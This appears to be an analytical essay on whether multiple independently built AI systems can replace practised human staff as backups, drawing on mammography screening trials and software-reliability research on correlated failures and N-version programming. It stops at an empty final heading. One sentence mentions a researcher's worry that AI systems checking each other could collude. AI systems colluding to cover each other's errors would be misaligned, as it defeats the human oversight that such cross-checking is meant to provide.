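# Can Diverse, Independent AI Systems Replace Human Backup Skills?

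## The proposal and what a backup has to do

Breast cancer screening is one of the first areas of medicine where AI has taken over decisions that trained staff used to make unaided. Screening programmes across Europe have every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) read twice, normally by two radiologists. The Berlin company Vara says around 97% of the images are normal. In September 2026 Vara obtained a CE mark, the certificate a medical device needs for sale in the European Union, for software that closes a case as normal without any radiologist looking at it, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*.

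A Spanish trial, reported in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), gives an idea of how much work AI can take over. Researchers ran two procedures side by side on the exams of 31,301 women. In one, two radiologists read each exam without knowing the other's verdict. In the other, software cleared low-risk exams without a radiologist, and radiologists read the rest twice with AI support. The AI procedure cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6% and found more cancers, 7.3 per 1,000 exams against 6.3. But its recall rate (the share of women called back for further tests) was 14.8% higher, so it missed the trial's target of a recall rate no worse than that of ordinary reading.

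Suppose a screening service permanently adopts such software, and its radiologists now do roughly a third of the reading they used to do. People who stop practising a skill tend to lose it, which is known as deskilling. If the software then fails, someone or something has to replace it. The service could pay to keep enough radiologists in practice, or it could stop doing so and keep a second and a third AI system from other developers.

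Several candidates exist for the second and third system. BBC News' *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported that the plan for EDITH, an English screening trial, included five AI platforms at 30 sites. The trial started in November 2026 and is to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

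### Redundancy, channels and common causes

A backup, or fallback, takes over a function or catches its errors when the usual means fails. Redundancy is having more than one means of performing the same function, and each means is called a channel. A channel can be a machine or a person. Two radiologists reading the same mammogram are two channels, and so are one radiologist and one AI system.

The political scientist Jonathan Bendor, quoted by Farnam Street, illustrated the idea with a car that has two brake circuits. Either circuit can stop the car, and a malfunction in one does not impair the other. The benefit depends on that second condition. Failures are independent when one channel's failure does not change the chance that another fails, and the chance that both fail is then the product of their separate chances. But if both circuits draw on one reservoir of brake fluid, a leak in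 the reservoir disables both. The leak is a common cause, meaning a single event or shared weakness that makes several channels fail together.

Design diversity is one way to guard against common causes of failure. It means building the channels with different people, methods or parts so that they do not share faults. *Homogeneous Redundancy*, from Australia's national science agency CSIRO, describes a pattern for AI systems without this diversity, in which identical components all process the same input and the system accepts a result only if they agree. Identical copies help if one server crashes, but not if the model has learned to misread a certain kind of tumour, because every copy has learned the same thing. The proposal to replace practised staff therefore depends on using systems from different developers and on those systems having different faults.

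### Three ways the first system can fail

The hardest failure to deal with is silent failure, a wrong output that nothing signals as wrong. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) gives the example of a credit-scoring model at a firm that starts serving a new group of customers. The model still scores every application on time and in the right format, but its scores fit the new customers less and less well. Monitors that check whether the service is up report no problem.

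In screening, a silent failure might begin when a hospital buys a new make of X-ray machine and the software misreads its images. Some women with cancer receive a letter saying their scan was normal. Nobody finds out until a tumour causes symptoms or a later screening round finds it. The researchers in the Spanish trial could compare the software's results with those of two radiologists because the radiologists were reading every exam anyway. A service that had given up those readings would have nothing to compare the software's results with.

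In an outage, a technical problem stops a channel from giving any output. The Business Index's *Why One Cloud Outage Could Take Down Every AI Company at Once* (2026) discusses the outages of 3 September 2026, when ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, three chatbots from rival companies, all went down. An outage is at least obvious, so staff know within minutes that they need something else.

In a withdrawal, the channel still works, but its owner or a government stops its use. The hospital's engineers cannot fix this, and how long it lasts depends on decisions made elsewhere. Dunham (2026), in *The case for keeping your AI options open*, reports that Michael Pelosi, an executive at the AI developer Cohere, cited the suspension of Anthropic, the developer of Claude, as a warning to companies that rely on one provider. Cohere competes with Anthropic, so Pelosi has a commercial interest in giving this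 warning, but the risk he describes is real.

### Three jobs for a backup

People use the word "backup" for at least three jobs. A backup may catch errors while the first system is running. It may take over the work when the first system stops. Or it may restore the first system, which means finding out what went wrong, fixing it and judging whether the fix worked.

An arrangement that does one of these jobs well can be useless for another. A standby AI that starts when the first system stops responding can carry on the work through an outage, but it does nothing against silent failure, because the first system keeps responding and the standby never starts. To catch errors, a second AI has to read the same scans in parallel with the first every day, including days when nothing is wrong.

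Even then it can only report a disagreement, and at present a person has to decide which reading is right. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* compares ordinary double reading at two UK centres with a procedure in which AI replaces the second reader. Human screen readings fell by 46%, but the number of cases sent to arbitration, where further readers settle the outcome, rose by 142% at one centre and 22% at the other. The software also excluded 8.7% of cases, which would still need two human readers. So this arrangement relies on practised radiologists to settle disputes and read the excluded cases.

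Even if those radiologists are excellent at catching errors, there might be too few of them to take over the whole job and clear a national backlog. If a service employed only enough radiologists for the workload in the AI half of the Spanish trial, losing the software would multiply their reading by about 2.7.

The differences that make a second AI useful as a checker also make it less useful as a replacement, because the surrounding software and staff have adapted to how the first system behaves. An engineer's blog, tianpan.co (2026), lists what can go wrong when a program switches from one vendor's language model to another's: the new model adds data fields that nobody requested, returns a list where the program expects a single item, or stops mid-output when it reaches a length limit. The switch to the backup happens only when the main model is already down, and the blog calls it the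 least-tested path in the system.

This problem also arises in mammography. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists, AI make a great team in screening mammo* reported a comparison of three vendors' systems, each of which gave every breast a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The researchers had to choose a threshold for calling a score suspicious, and they chose one that matched the radiologists' specificity, the share of healthy women correctly passed as healthy, which was 96.6%. A hospital that swaps in a new system has to make the same choice, and it needs scans with known answers to choose well. Restoring a faulty system requires the same kind of scans, plus people who can tell whether the answers are right.

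### Reasons to prefer another machine

The first argument for the proposal is cost. Organisations adopt AI largely to save on skilled labour, and keeping staff in practice gives up part of that saving, because people can only practise on work the AI could have done. A second AI is likely to be cheaper than a reserve of specialists in most fields, although CSIRO lists extra running costs and slower results among the drawbacks of redundant components.

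Mammography specialists may also be hard to find at any price. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* describes double reading as resource-intensive and a growing strain on radiology services, at a time when qualified radiologists are scarce worldwide. A service that wanted to keep practised readers in reserve would have to draw on the same short supply.

An AI backup also has advantages over human staff in speed and scale. If a contract and a tested connection are in place, a second provider can take over in seconds at any hour, and can absorb the full workload if it has the computing capacity. Recalled staff need rotas, logins and perhaps retraining, and few employers would pay for enough idle specialists to cover a sudden near-tripling of the load.

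The most persuasive reason for the proposal is that the human backup may not actually work. Shelby argues that human oversight counts as a safeguard only if there are staff to take over, they can still work without the AI, and they practise often enough to keep the skill. He calls the fallback "fictional" where a firm has let the manual process decline. A manager at such a firm can realistically choose only between a second AI and no backup. This is a strong argument for organisations that have already neglected their staff's skills, but a weaker one for starting to neglect them, since the proposal would give up the regular practice that maintains them.

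### Who holds this view

Explicit defences of the whole proposal are hard to find. The researcher Eric Drexler has argued for having diverse AI systems check one another, but he worries about AI systems colluding, not about people losing their skills. The idea appears mostly as an assumption in advice on buying and designing AI. In its design guidance, Microsoft tells product teams that an AI system that reaches a set limit on confidence or performance should fall back to either another automated solution or a human. TechRadar's *AI vendor dependency is becoming a resilience risk*, an opinion piece from August 2026, is typical of the trade press in treating reliance on one vendor as the danger.

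Shelby warns about fictional fallbacks, but his own scheme for financial firms similarly groups two different kinds of fallback together. He calls an AI component "substitutable" if the firm could adopt another model or provider, and "degradable" if it could revert to a manual process or a simple set of rules. For critical services, he puts both in the same tier and tells firms to rehearse the fallback in either case. A firm with a second provider lined up therefore ranks the same as one that has kept a staffed manual process. Shelby does not claim that the two protect against the same failures, but a reader filling in a risk register could easily assume they do.

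Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) observe in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that people assume a variety of providers, training data and designs will make models less alike, but that evidence on this was lacking. Gradient Institute (2026), an Australian research organisation, writes of the "presumed resilience of redundancy" and warns that systems built on different models can still share blind spots.

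### The argument in numbered premises

Since nobody seems to have set the argument out in full, it has to be reconstructed. A version that would justify letting human skills go runs as follows:

1. AI systems that different developers build separately also fail separately.
2. Whatever overlap remains between their failures is small, or engineers can remove it.
3. The systems do not share suppliers, so no single technical fault or legal order stops them all.
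4. Humans would do no better as a backup than another AI.
5. Joint failure, in which every channel fails in the same period or on the same case, is rare or mild enough to tolerate.

Conclusion: an organisation that keeps several independently built AI systems does not need to keep staff who can do the work unaided.

Premises 1 and 2 matter most for silent failure. If two systems make the same mistake on the same scan, their agreement looks like confirmation. A defender who has to give up premise 1 can fall back on premise 2 and say that developers could make their systems differ if customers asked. Premise 3 concerns outages and withdrawals. It can fail even where premises 1 and 2 hold, for example when two models with quite different errors run in the same data centre.

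Premise 4 turns an argument for a second AI into an argument against keeping practised staff. Someone could accept the first three premises and still want both kinds of backup. Premise 4 also has to hold for all three jobs, including restoring a system that has gone wrong, and whether it is true depends on which humans the second AI is compared with. It is much easier for a second AI to outperform a radiologist who has not read scans without AI for five years than one who does so every week.

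Whether premise 5 holds depends on the function. A screening programme can postpone a week of appointments with modest harm, but an emergency dispatch centre cannot put off calls for even an hour. How much joint failure a function would have to tolerate depends on how far the real systems are from being independent, and small departures from independence matter more than people might expect.

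## Independent failure and the arithmetic of redundancy

If systems A and B fail independently, the chance that both fail is P(A) × P(B). Suppose two screening systems each misread 1 scan in 1,000, and their errors are independent. Out of a million scans, each would misread about 1,000, but both would misread the same scan only about once. With a third independent system of the same accuracy, all three would misread the same scan about once in a billion.

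Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, observe that an engineer could build an arbitrarily reliable system from arbitrarily unreliable parts if the parts failed completely independently. They regard this as little more than a curiosity, because real components almost never do. How much of the reliability gain is lost depends on why the failures overlap. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume for now that the service gets the right answer whenever at least one system has it. This is generous, since somebody has to settle disagreements between systems.

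### Shared causes and the beta-factor model

Reliability engineers' simplest tool for overlapping failures is the beta-factor model. In the version that PTC's *Beta Factor Model* describes for users of the company's reliability software, a common cause disables every component in the group at once. Let p be the chance that one system fails, and β the share of its failures that come from the common cause. The chance that all n systems fail is then roughly

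βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

The βp term is the chance that the common cause occurs, and the rest is the chance that all n systems fail for separate reasons.

If p = 0.001 and β = 0.1, one failure in ten has a common cause, and the common-cause term is 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. With two systems, the chance that both fail separately adds 0.00000081, which makes the total about 1 in 9,900. With five systems, the chance that all fail separately is less than one in a quadrillion, but the total is still 1 in 10,000. The second system cuts failures about tenfold, and the next three together cut them by less than 1% more.

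Even a very small β substantially raises the joint failure rate if the systems are reliable. Suppose two systems each fail one time in a thousand, and one in a thousand of those failures has a common cause. They then fail together about twice in a million, double the rate under independence. To get close to the independent rate, β has to be well below p, so more reliable systems have to be separated more completely.

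ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* works through an example with two redundant computer disks, where 8% of each disk's failure rate comes from causes that disable both. The chance of losing both within a year is 0.0016. Ignoring the shared causes would give 0.0003.

The nuclear industry has tried to measure these shares for decades. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses records from US plants to estimate that, when a motor-driven pump fails to start, there is about a 1.1% chance that the same event disables both pumps of a pair. The estimate is 1.5% for failures caused by design, manufacture or installation, and 3.5% for environmental causes such as debris or extreme temperatures.

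Such estimates need a lot of data. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) advises analysts to pool records from many plants, because a single plant has too few multiple failures to estimate its own share. Even pooled data are becoming sparse. Ma and colleagues count 164 common-cause events in 1997–2001 and only 13 in 2017–2020. A hospital with two AI readers would need a similar pool, and it could not simply use the figure for pumps. If both readers were copies of the same model, β for misread scans would be close to 1.

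The model's main simplification is that a cause affects either one component or all of them. PTC's *Common Cause Failure Models* notes that it ignores causes that affect several components but not all, such as a faulty update that reaches three systems out of five. The alpha-factor model, which Ma and colleagues use, assigns a separate share of failure events to each number of components that fail together.

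Both models suit outages and withdrawals fairly well, because a power cut or a legal order is an event that affects several systems at once. They fit silent failure less well, because two systems can misread the same scan when no event has affected either one.

### Hard cases and the Eckhardt–Lee model

Eckhardt and Lee showed why in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985). They analyzed N-version programming, in which several teams each write a program from the same specification and the programs vote on the output. Their argument applies to any task in which some cases are harder than others.

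Developers could plausibly build many different systems for reading mammograms. The difficulty of a given scan x, written θ(x), is the share of all such systems that would misread it. If someone picks a system and a scan at random, the chance of an error is the average difficulty, p.

Now let two teams build a system each without ever speaking to each other. On a particular scan x, their errors are independent, so the chance that both misread it is θ(x) × θ(x). But the service does not know which scan will come next, so it has to average θ² over all scans. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, which gives

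P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ)

The p² term is the probability that both systems fail if their failures are independent. The variance measures how much difficulty differs from scan to scan. It is never negative, and it is zero only if every scan is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee thought equal difficulty unlikely in most applications, and it is hard to imagine for mammograms.

They illustrate the result with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another 60%. If the condition is chosen at random, each coin lands tails half the time overall, so independence would give two tails in 25% of tosses. The real figure is 26%, even though neither coin has any effect on the other.

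The gap is much wider when failures are rare and concentrated. Suppose 99% of scans are easy and no system misreads them, while each system has a 10% chance of misreading any scan in the remaining 1%. Each system then misreads 1 scan in 1,000. The chance that two systems both misread a given scan is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times what it would be if their errors were independent. If system A misreads a scan, that scan must be a hard one, so system B's chance of misreading it is 10% rather than 0.1%.

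Littlewood and colleagues give an example with five kinds of input and four possible programs. The chance that a single program fails is 0.0058, and the chance that both programs in a pair fail is 0.0037. If failures were independent, the chance for a pair would be 0.0000336. Adding a second program therefore removes only about a third of the failures, despite the cost of writing it.

With two systems, the hard-scan example and the beta-factor example give almost the same answer. With more systems they come apart:

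| Number of systems | Independent failures | Common cause, β = 0.1 | 1% of scans hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 1 quadrillion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |

So a buyer who has measured how often two systems fail together still cannot tell how much a third or a fifth would help. More systems keep helping if the overlap comes from scans that are merely hard, but not if it comes from scans that every system misreads. If 1 scan in 10,000 contains a cancer that no software can detect, that scan's difficulty is 1, and the chance of joint failure can never fall below 1 in 10,000.

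Better systems do not solve the problem by themselves. Suppose developers improve their training data until only 0.1% of scans are hard, with the same 10% error rate on those. Each system now misreads 1 scan in 10,000, and both misread the same scan in 1 case in 100,000. Both rates are improvements, but adding the second system still cuts errors only tenfold, and the pair's error rate is now a thousand times what it would be if the systems failed independently.

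Difficulty can also come from how a program combines its results. Bishop's *Review of Software Design Diversity* (1995) describes nuclear reactor shutdown programs in which an output switched on if any one of several conditions was true. An error in calculating one condition had no effect while another condition was true, because the output was already on. When all the other conditions were false, errors in both programs could affect the output at the same time. The programs therefore failed together more often than independence predicts, even when their errors were unrelated.

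Eckhardt and Lee's result describes the average pair of programs, and a particular pair may do better or worse. The result is also hard to apply to a one-off flight controller, because estimating θ(x) requires many separately written programs for the same job. AI systems are easier to study this way because many models already do the same tasks, so Kim and colleagues could measure how much language models' errors overlap.

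### When developers use different methods

Eckhardt and Lee treat both teams as drawing from the same pool of possible systems, so a scan that is hard for one team is equally hard for the other. Littlewood and Miller dropped that assumption in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). They let each development method have its own difficulty function, θA for method A and θB for method B. The chance that both systems fail becomes

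P(both fail) = pA × pB + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if cases that are hard for A tend to be hard for B too. It is negative if A's hard cases tend to be easy for B, and the pair then does better than it would if A and B failed independently.

For example, suppose half of all scans show dense breasts and half show fatty ones. System A misreads 18 in 10,000 dense scans and 2 in 10,000 fatty ones, and system B does the reverse. Each misreads 1 scan in 1,000 overall. On either kind of scan, the chance that both are wrong is 0.0018 × 0.0002, or about 0.36 in a million. If their errors were independent across all scans, the chance would be 1 in a million.

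This result depends on every scan in the example being harder than average for one of the systems, which is unusual. In a more realistic case, 98% of scans are easy enough that neither system ever misreads them, 1% show faint calcium specks, and 1% show distorted tissue. System A misreads 9% of the scans with specks and 1% of those with distortion, and B does the reverse. Each still misreads 1 scan in 1,000 overall, and their weaknesses are still opposite. But they now fail together on 18 scans in a million, 18 times as many as if their errors were independent.

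The different methods do help, because two systems both built by method A would fail together more often, on 82 scans in a million. Littlewood and colleagues think real pairs built by different methods will usually also do better than the Eckhardt–Lee model implies, but with a covariance above zero. They see no way at present to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application.

Failures can be negatively correlated. Bishop reports pairs of faults in the reactor programs that never caused a joint failure. When one program got a certain yes-or-no value wrong, it always produced a 1, and when the other got it wrong, it always produced a 0. Since only one of those values could be wrong on any given input, one program was right whenever the other failed. But Bishop could only discover this by switching individual faults on and off in finished programs, which a customer choosing between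 two vendors cannot do.

A second system can also be too inaccurate for its differences from the first to help. If system A from the example with specks and distortion is paired with a system that misreads 10% of the scans with specks and 50% of those with distortion, both fail on the same scan 140 times in a million, compared with 82 for two systems built by method A. This happens even though the second system does worst on the scans that A handles better, as the customer wanted. Littlewood and colleagues describe the same trade-off for a project manager, who would need detailed figures on each method's strengths to make the choice and rarely has them.

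### A majority vote of three

With three systems, the service can follow the majority when they disagree, but two wrong systems then outvote a correct one. If each system fails independently with chance p, the vote fails with chance 3p² − 2p³. Adding the chances that each of the three pairs fails gives 3p², but this counts the case where all three systems fail three times, once for each pair. Subtracting 2p³ leaves that case counted once. For p = 0.001, the result is about 3 errors per million scans.

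In the example where 1% of scans are hard and each system misreads a tenth of them, the vote is wrong on 2.8% of the hard scans, or 280 per million scans overall. A single system makes 1,000 errors per million. Adding two systems therefore cuts errors by a factor of 3.6. If the systems' errors were independent across all scans, the factor would be more than 300.

Voting increases errors on scans that most systems misread. If 60% of possible systems misread a certain kind of scan, a majority vote of three systems is wrong 65% of the time, and a vote of 21 is wrong about 83% of the time. Eckhardt and Lee calculated the effects of voting for some invented but plausible spreads of difficulty. In one, the average program failed on 2 inputs in 10,000, and the target was a failure chance below one in a billion. Five programs would have been enough if their failures were independent, but 17 were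 needed. In another, more than half of all programs failed on a few rare inputs. The failure rate was lowest with seven programs and rose when more were added.

Making the systems different does not always help a vote either. Suppose there are three rare kinds of scan, each making up 5 scans in 10,000. System A misreads the first and second kinds, B the second and third, and C the first and third. Each system is therefore wrong on 10 scans in 10,000. At least one system reads every scan correctly, so a perfect referee could always find a right answer. But two systems are wrong on every scan of these three kinds, so a majority vote is wrong on 15 scans in 10,000. The service would make fewer errors using any one system alone.

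Screening also lacks a safeguard that some other uses have. Two programs that calculate an aircraft's speed can both be wrong but give different numbers, which at least reveals a problem. When screening systems can only answer "normal" or "recall", two that are wrong about the same scan always agree.

Measured results fall between the extremes. In *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) reanalysed the 27 programs from an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson. The average program failed on 698 inputs per million and the average vote of three on 37, a 19-fold improvement. If the programs had failed independently at the average rate, a vote of three would have failed on about 1.5. In a later experiment with 20 programs, voting improved on a single program by a factor of 2 to 64 across six test conditions. The gain was smallest in the condition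 where single programs were most reliable, whereas the Knight and Leveson data pointed towards larger gains for better programs. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that it is very difficult, perhaps impossible, to predict which pattern a new project will follow.

### Why testing cannot settle the matter

Instead of relying on theory, an organisation could run its systems side by side and count how often they fail together. This works for modest targets. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that about 4,600 cases in a row without a failure give 99% confidence that the failure rate is no worse than 1 in 1,000, and that 1 in 10,000 takes about 46,000 cases. The number grows in proportion, so showing a joint failure rate of no more than 1 in a million would take about 4.6 million cases with known answers and no joint failures.

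At the detection rates in the Spanish trial, radiologists or software would find roughly 4,400 to 5,100 cancers among the nearly 700,000 women in the EDITH trial. If two AI systems read every scan and never missed the same one of these cancers, that would show only that they both miss no more than about 1 cancer in 1,000. The count would also exclude any cancers that nobody found.

The count may also have to start again after a repair. Littlewood and colleagues consider it prudent to treat a repaired program as a new one, because the repair may have introduced a new fault. An AI developer that updates its model several times a year would have to keep restarting the count. Results also hold only for the conditions tested, so a hospital that buys a new make of X-ray machine could not rely on the old figures.

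Testing is an impractical way to show that a system is reliable enough for the most demanding uses. Aviation authorities want catastrophic failures of critical aircraft systems to be rarer than one in a billion flying hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, conclude that an observer with no prior opinion who sees a system run for t hours without failure should give even odds that it will run for another t hours. Even odds on a billion hours therefore require a billion hours of faultless testing, or about 114,000 years. Running many copies in parallel shortens the test, but Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, calculate that testing to a similar standard would take 114 years even with 10,000 copies.

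An engineer might try to get round this with redundancy, by testing each program separately to a modest standard and then multiplying their failure probabilities. Almost all of the apparent reliability then comes from assuming that the programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli take three programs that vote once a second, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failing per run. If failures are independent, the vote fails about once in 100 million hours. Without that assumption, the chance of failure in any hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

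Littlewood and Strigini point out that measuring the overlap directly brings back the original problem, because joint failures are too rare to observe. In Butler and Finelli's example, each program fails once in 100,000 hours and the programs fail together once in 10 million hours. A 100-year test would have about a 92% chance of recording no joint failure. Engineers might then conclude that the programs fail independently, which would make their estimate of the system's failure rate about 300 times too low.

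An engineer who needs to show a very low probability of failure has a strong incentive to assume that failures are independent, because no feasible test can demonstrate this without that assumption. Experiments can still refute the assumption, but only with programs that fail often enough for joint failures to occur during the test.

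## Whether separately written programs fail separately

Since the 1980s, software engineers have been testing the first premise, that separately written programs fail separately. In the usual experiment, researchers run N-version programs, which are written separately to the same specification, on the same inputs and count how often two or more fail on the same one.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

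In the best-known experiment, described in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to write the same program for a simple anti-missile system. The program takes up to 100 points from a simulated radar, checks 15 conditions (for example, whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given size) and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students could not discuss the work with each other but could consult any reference book, like programmers at two separate companies.

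Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran it on a million more inputs and compared its 241 outputs for each input with those of a reference program. A single wrong output counted as a failure. Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, including six that never failed.

Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once. A blog, Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming*, calculates that independence would have produced about 127 joint failures. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was

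z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))

where K is the number of inputs on which two or more programs failed, n is the number of inputs, and P is the chance of such a joint failure if the programs fail independently. The statistic gives the gap between the observed and expected counts in standard deviations. Anything above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level, and the result was 100.51.

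Some programs written at different universities failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and an Irvine program failed on all of them. The Irvine program failed on 936 inputs in total, so if the two had failed independently, they would probably have had no failures in common.

The researchers found 45 faults in the programs, and about half involved more than one program. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 0 or 180 degrees if the points are in line. More than one student forgot one of these cases. The mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did.

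A shared mistake does not always make programs fail together, though. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does when a computer rounds its numbers. This fault made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made programs fail together on only eight inputs.

Different mistakes can also cause joint failures. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, found apparently unrelated errors that made programs fail on the same inputs, because those inputs were difficult for several parts of the solution. We would expect this from the Eckhardt–Lee model, which requires only that some inputs be harder than others. The students seem to have noticed the hard parts themselves, since their answers were surprisingly similar when Knight and Leveson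 asked what had given them the most trouble.

### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), who had proposed N-version programming with Liming Chen, did not accept the result, nor did several of his former students. Around 1990, Knight and Leveson quoted their objections and answered them one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

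The critics objected mainly to the experiment's method. They said it had measured casual classroom programming, with too little testing and a specification of only six pages, and that proper N-version programming required a much stricter process. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The 200 tests were only an entry check, and the students had already tested their own work. One Irvine participant had more than ten years of professional experience, yet his program's failures still overlapped with those of a Virginia student who had none. UCLA's latest specification was 64 pages long because it prescribed algorithms and variables, which left programmers less room to differ.

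The critics also said that their own experiment had produced a different result. UCLA teams had written six programs in six languages, and among the 82 faults they removed before accepting the programs, only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that UCLA had counted faults, but a vote depends on whether programs fail on the same input. UCLA had not published failure rates or tested for independence. The reply is convincing on this point, especially since different faults had caused joint failures in Knight and Leveson's own programs.

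One former student, Mark Joseph, argued that when three programs give three different wrong answers, no one is misled, because the voter can detect the disagreement. Knight and Leveson answered that a system has still failed if it gives no answer when it should. Who is right depends on whether the extra programs are meant to catch errors or to keep a service running.

The complaint about method was harder to dismiss. Knight and Leveson could fairly say that nobody had shown a stricter process would help, but they had not ruled this out. They did cite a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail together. They claimed only that independence had not held for this one problem, and they called for more experiments.

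### NASA's experiment and its repeat

NASA had already started a larger experiment in 1985. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) analysed 20 programs written by 60 programmers from four universities. The programs estimated the acceleration of an aircraft or spacecraft from eight sensors, some of which might be broken. According to Knight and Leveson, the development method closely resembled UCLA's, and the programs still did not fail independently.

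Littlewood and colleagues found that voting among these 20 programs helped far more in some test conditions than in others. In the hardest condition, two sensors had already failed and another failed during the test. The average program was wrong on 28,928 inputs per million, and the average vote of three on about 2,400. If the programs had failed independently and at equal rates, the vote would have been wrong on about 2,460, so voting did roughly as well as independence predicts. In the easiest condition, the average program was wrong on 38 inputs per million and the average vote on 18, when independence predicts about 0.004. Unequal rates would lower both predictions, so assuming equal rates makes the programs' failures look closer to independent than they were. Where programs were already very reliable, most of the remaining failures were shared, and voting could do little to correct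 them.

A repeat of the NASA experiment produced the best result for the premise. *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, by Cai, Lyu and Vouk, describes how 34 student teams in Hong Kong wrote the same program in 2002 from a corrected specification. After about 1,200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran each program on 100,000 random inputs. Thirty of the programs never failed, and the other four failed 2, 618, 1,351 and 2,760 times. Overall, there were 57 inputs on which two programs failed together, close to the 63 or so expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently.

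This evidence comes from only a handful of faulty programs, and one especially bad program was involved in all 57 joint failures. Before acceptance, 13 of the 34 student teams had made the same error in setting the display mode, and four had forgotten to trim the sensor readings to 12 bits. Eleven teams in the NASA project had also forgotten to trim the readings 17 years earlier, in another country and another programming language. The acceptance tests caught the students' errors before they could cause joint failures in use. So thorough testing can remove shared faults, contrary to what Knight and Leveson suspected, but only where the testers know the right answers and think to test the right cases.

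### Programs by AI coding agents

N-version programming never spread far beyond safety-critical systems, partly because paying several teams to write the same program is expensive. AI coding agents, which use a language model to write and run code, have made extra programs cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) therefore repeated the 1986 experiment with agents instead of students.

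Twenty-three models, running in five agent products (Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and OpenCode), received the original specification word for word. Each model wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, which gave 69 configurations. Of these, 48 passed the 200 entry tests, and 27 of those never failed on the million inputs that followed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, while about 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently (z = 29.2).

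Changing the agent made little difference. The 21 programs that failed at least once form 210 pairs. Among pairs from the same agent, 65% failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of pairs from different agents. Each model ran in only one agent, so pairs from different agents also came from different models. Changing the language made a similarly small difference, with 63% of same-language pairs and 55% of different-language pairs failing on exactly the same inputs.

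The counts of identical pairs are possible only if 16 of the 21 faulty programs failed on exactly the same inputs. This group accounts for almost all of the joint failures. In each language, two or more programs failed together on 419 inputs, and pooling all three languages raises the total only to 429. The 429 joint failures are therefore better thought of as one widely shared mistake than as hundreds of separate coincidences, so the experiment is weaker evidence about programming in general than a z of 29.2 suggests. It does show that the same mistake can occur in rival companies' products and in three languages.

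The mistake was in two of the 15 conditions, which ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The right method is to find the smallest circle that contains all three. Many of the programs instead found the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes much larger, for example when the points are almost in a straight line.

### The specification as a common cause

All the programs in these experiments were written from the same specification, so an error in it can reach all of them. If three programs calculate drug doses from a specification that sets the maximum dose too high, all three will approve the same overdose, and a vote among them will not catch the error.

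This would not count as a failure in the experiments above, because the researchers judge each program against a reference program that follows the same specification. Their totals therefore leave out every case in which all the programs follow a specification that is wrong.

Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors they saw to weaknesses in the specification, but their own analysis of the faults traces only two conditions to ambiguous wording, both involving angles. The specification leaves unclear whether a program should compare the angle between two lines or the rest of the full turn. The two methods should agree, but the required rounding rule makes them disagree in borderline cases. The circle mistake, which did far more damage, was an ordinary error in a hard piece of geometry. Knight and Leveson also thought that ambiguity had caused none of the shared faults in their experiment,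 since they had corrected the specification after its use in an earlier project.

A specification can therefore cause joint failures because it is unclear or because the task it describes is difficult. Clearer writing helps only with the first problem. Cai and colleagues suggest that mistakes and ambiguities in the original NASA specification explain some of the faults that appeared in the NASA programs but not in the Hong Kong ones. But the two projects differed in other ways, so it is unclear how much the corrected specification helped.

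Another option is to write more than one specification. Knight and Leveson mention a project in which engineers wrote two independently and compared them before anyone wrote a program. A UCLA experiment used three specifications, but the same person wrote them all, so they differed in little besides language.

### Twelve models and 224 problems

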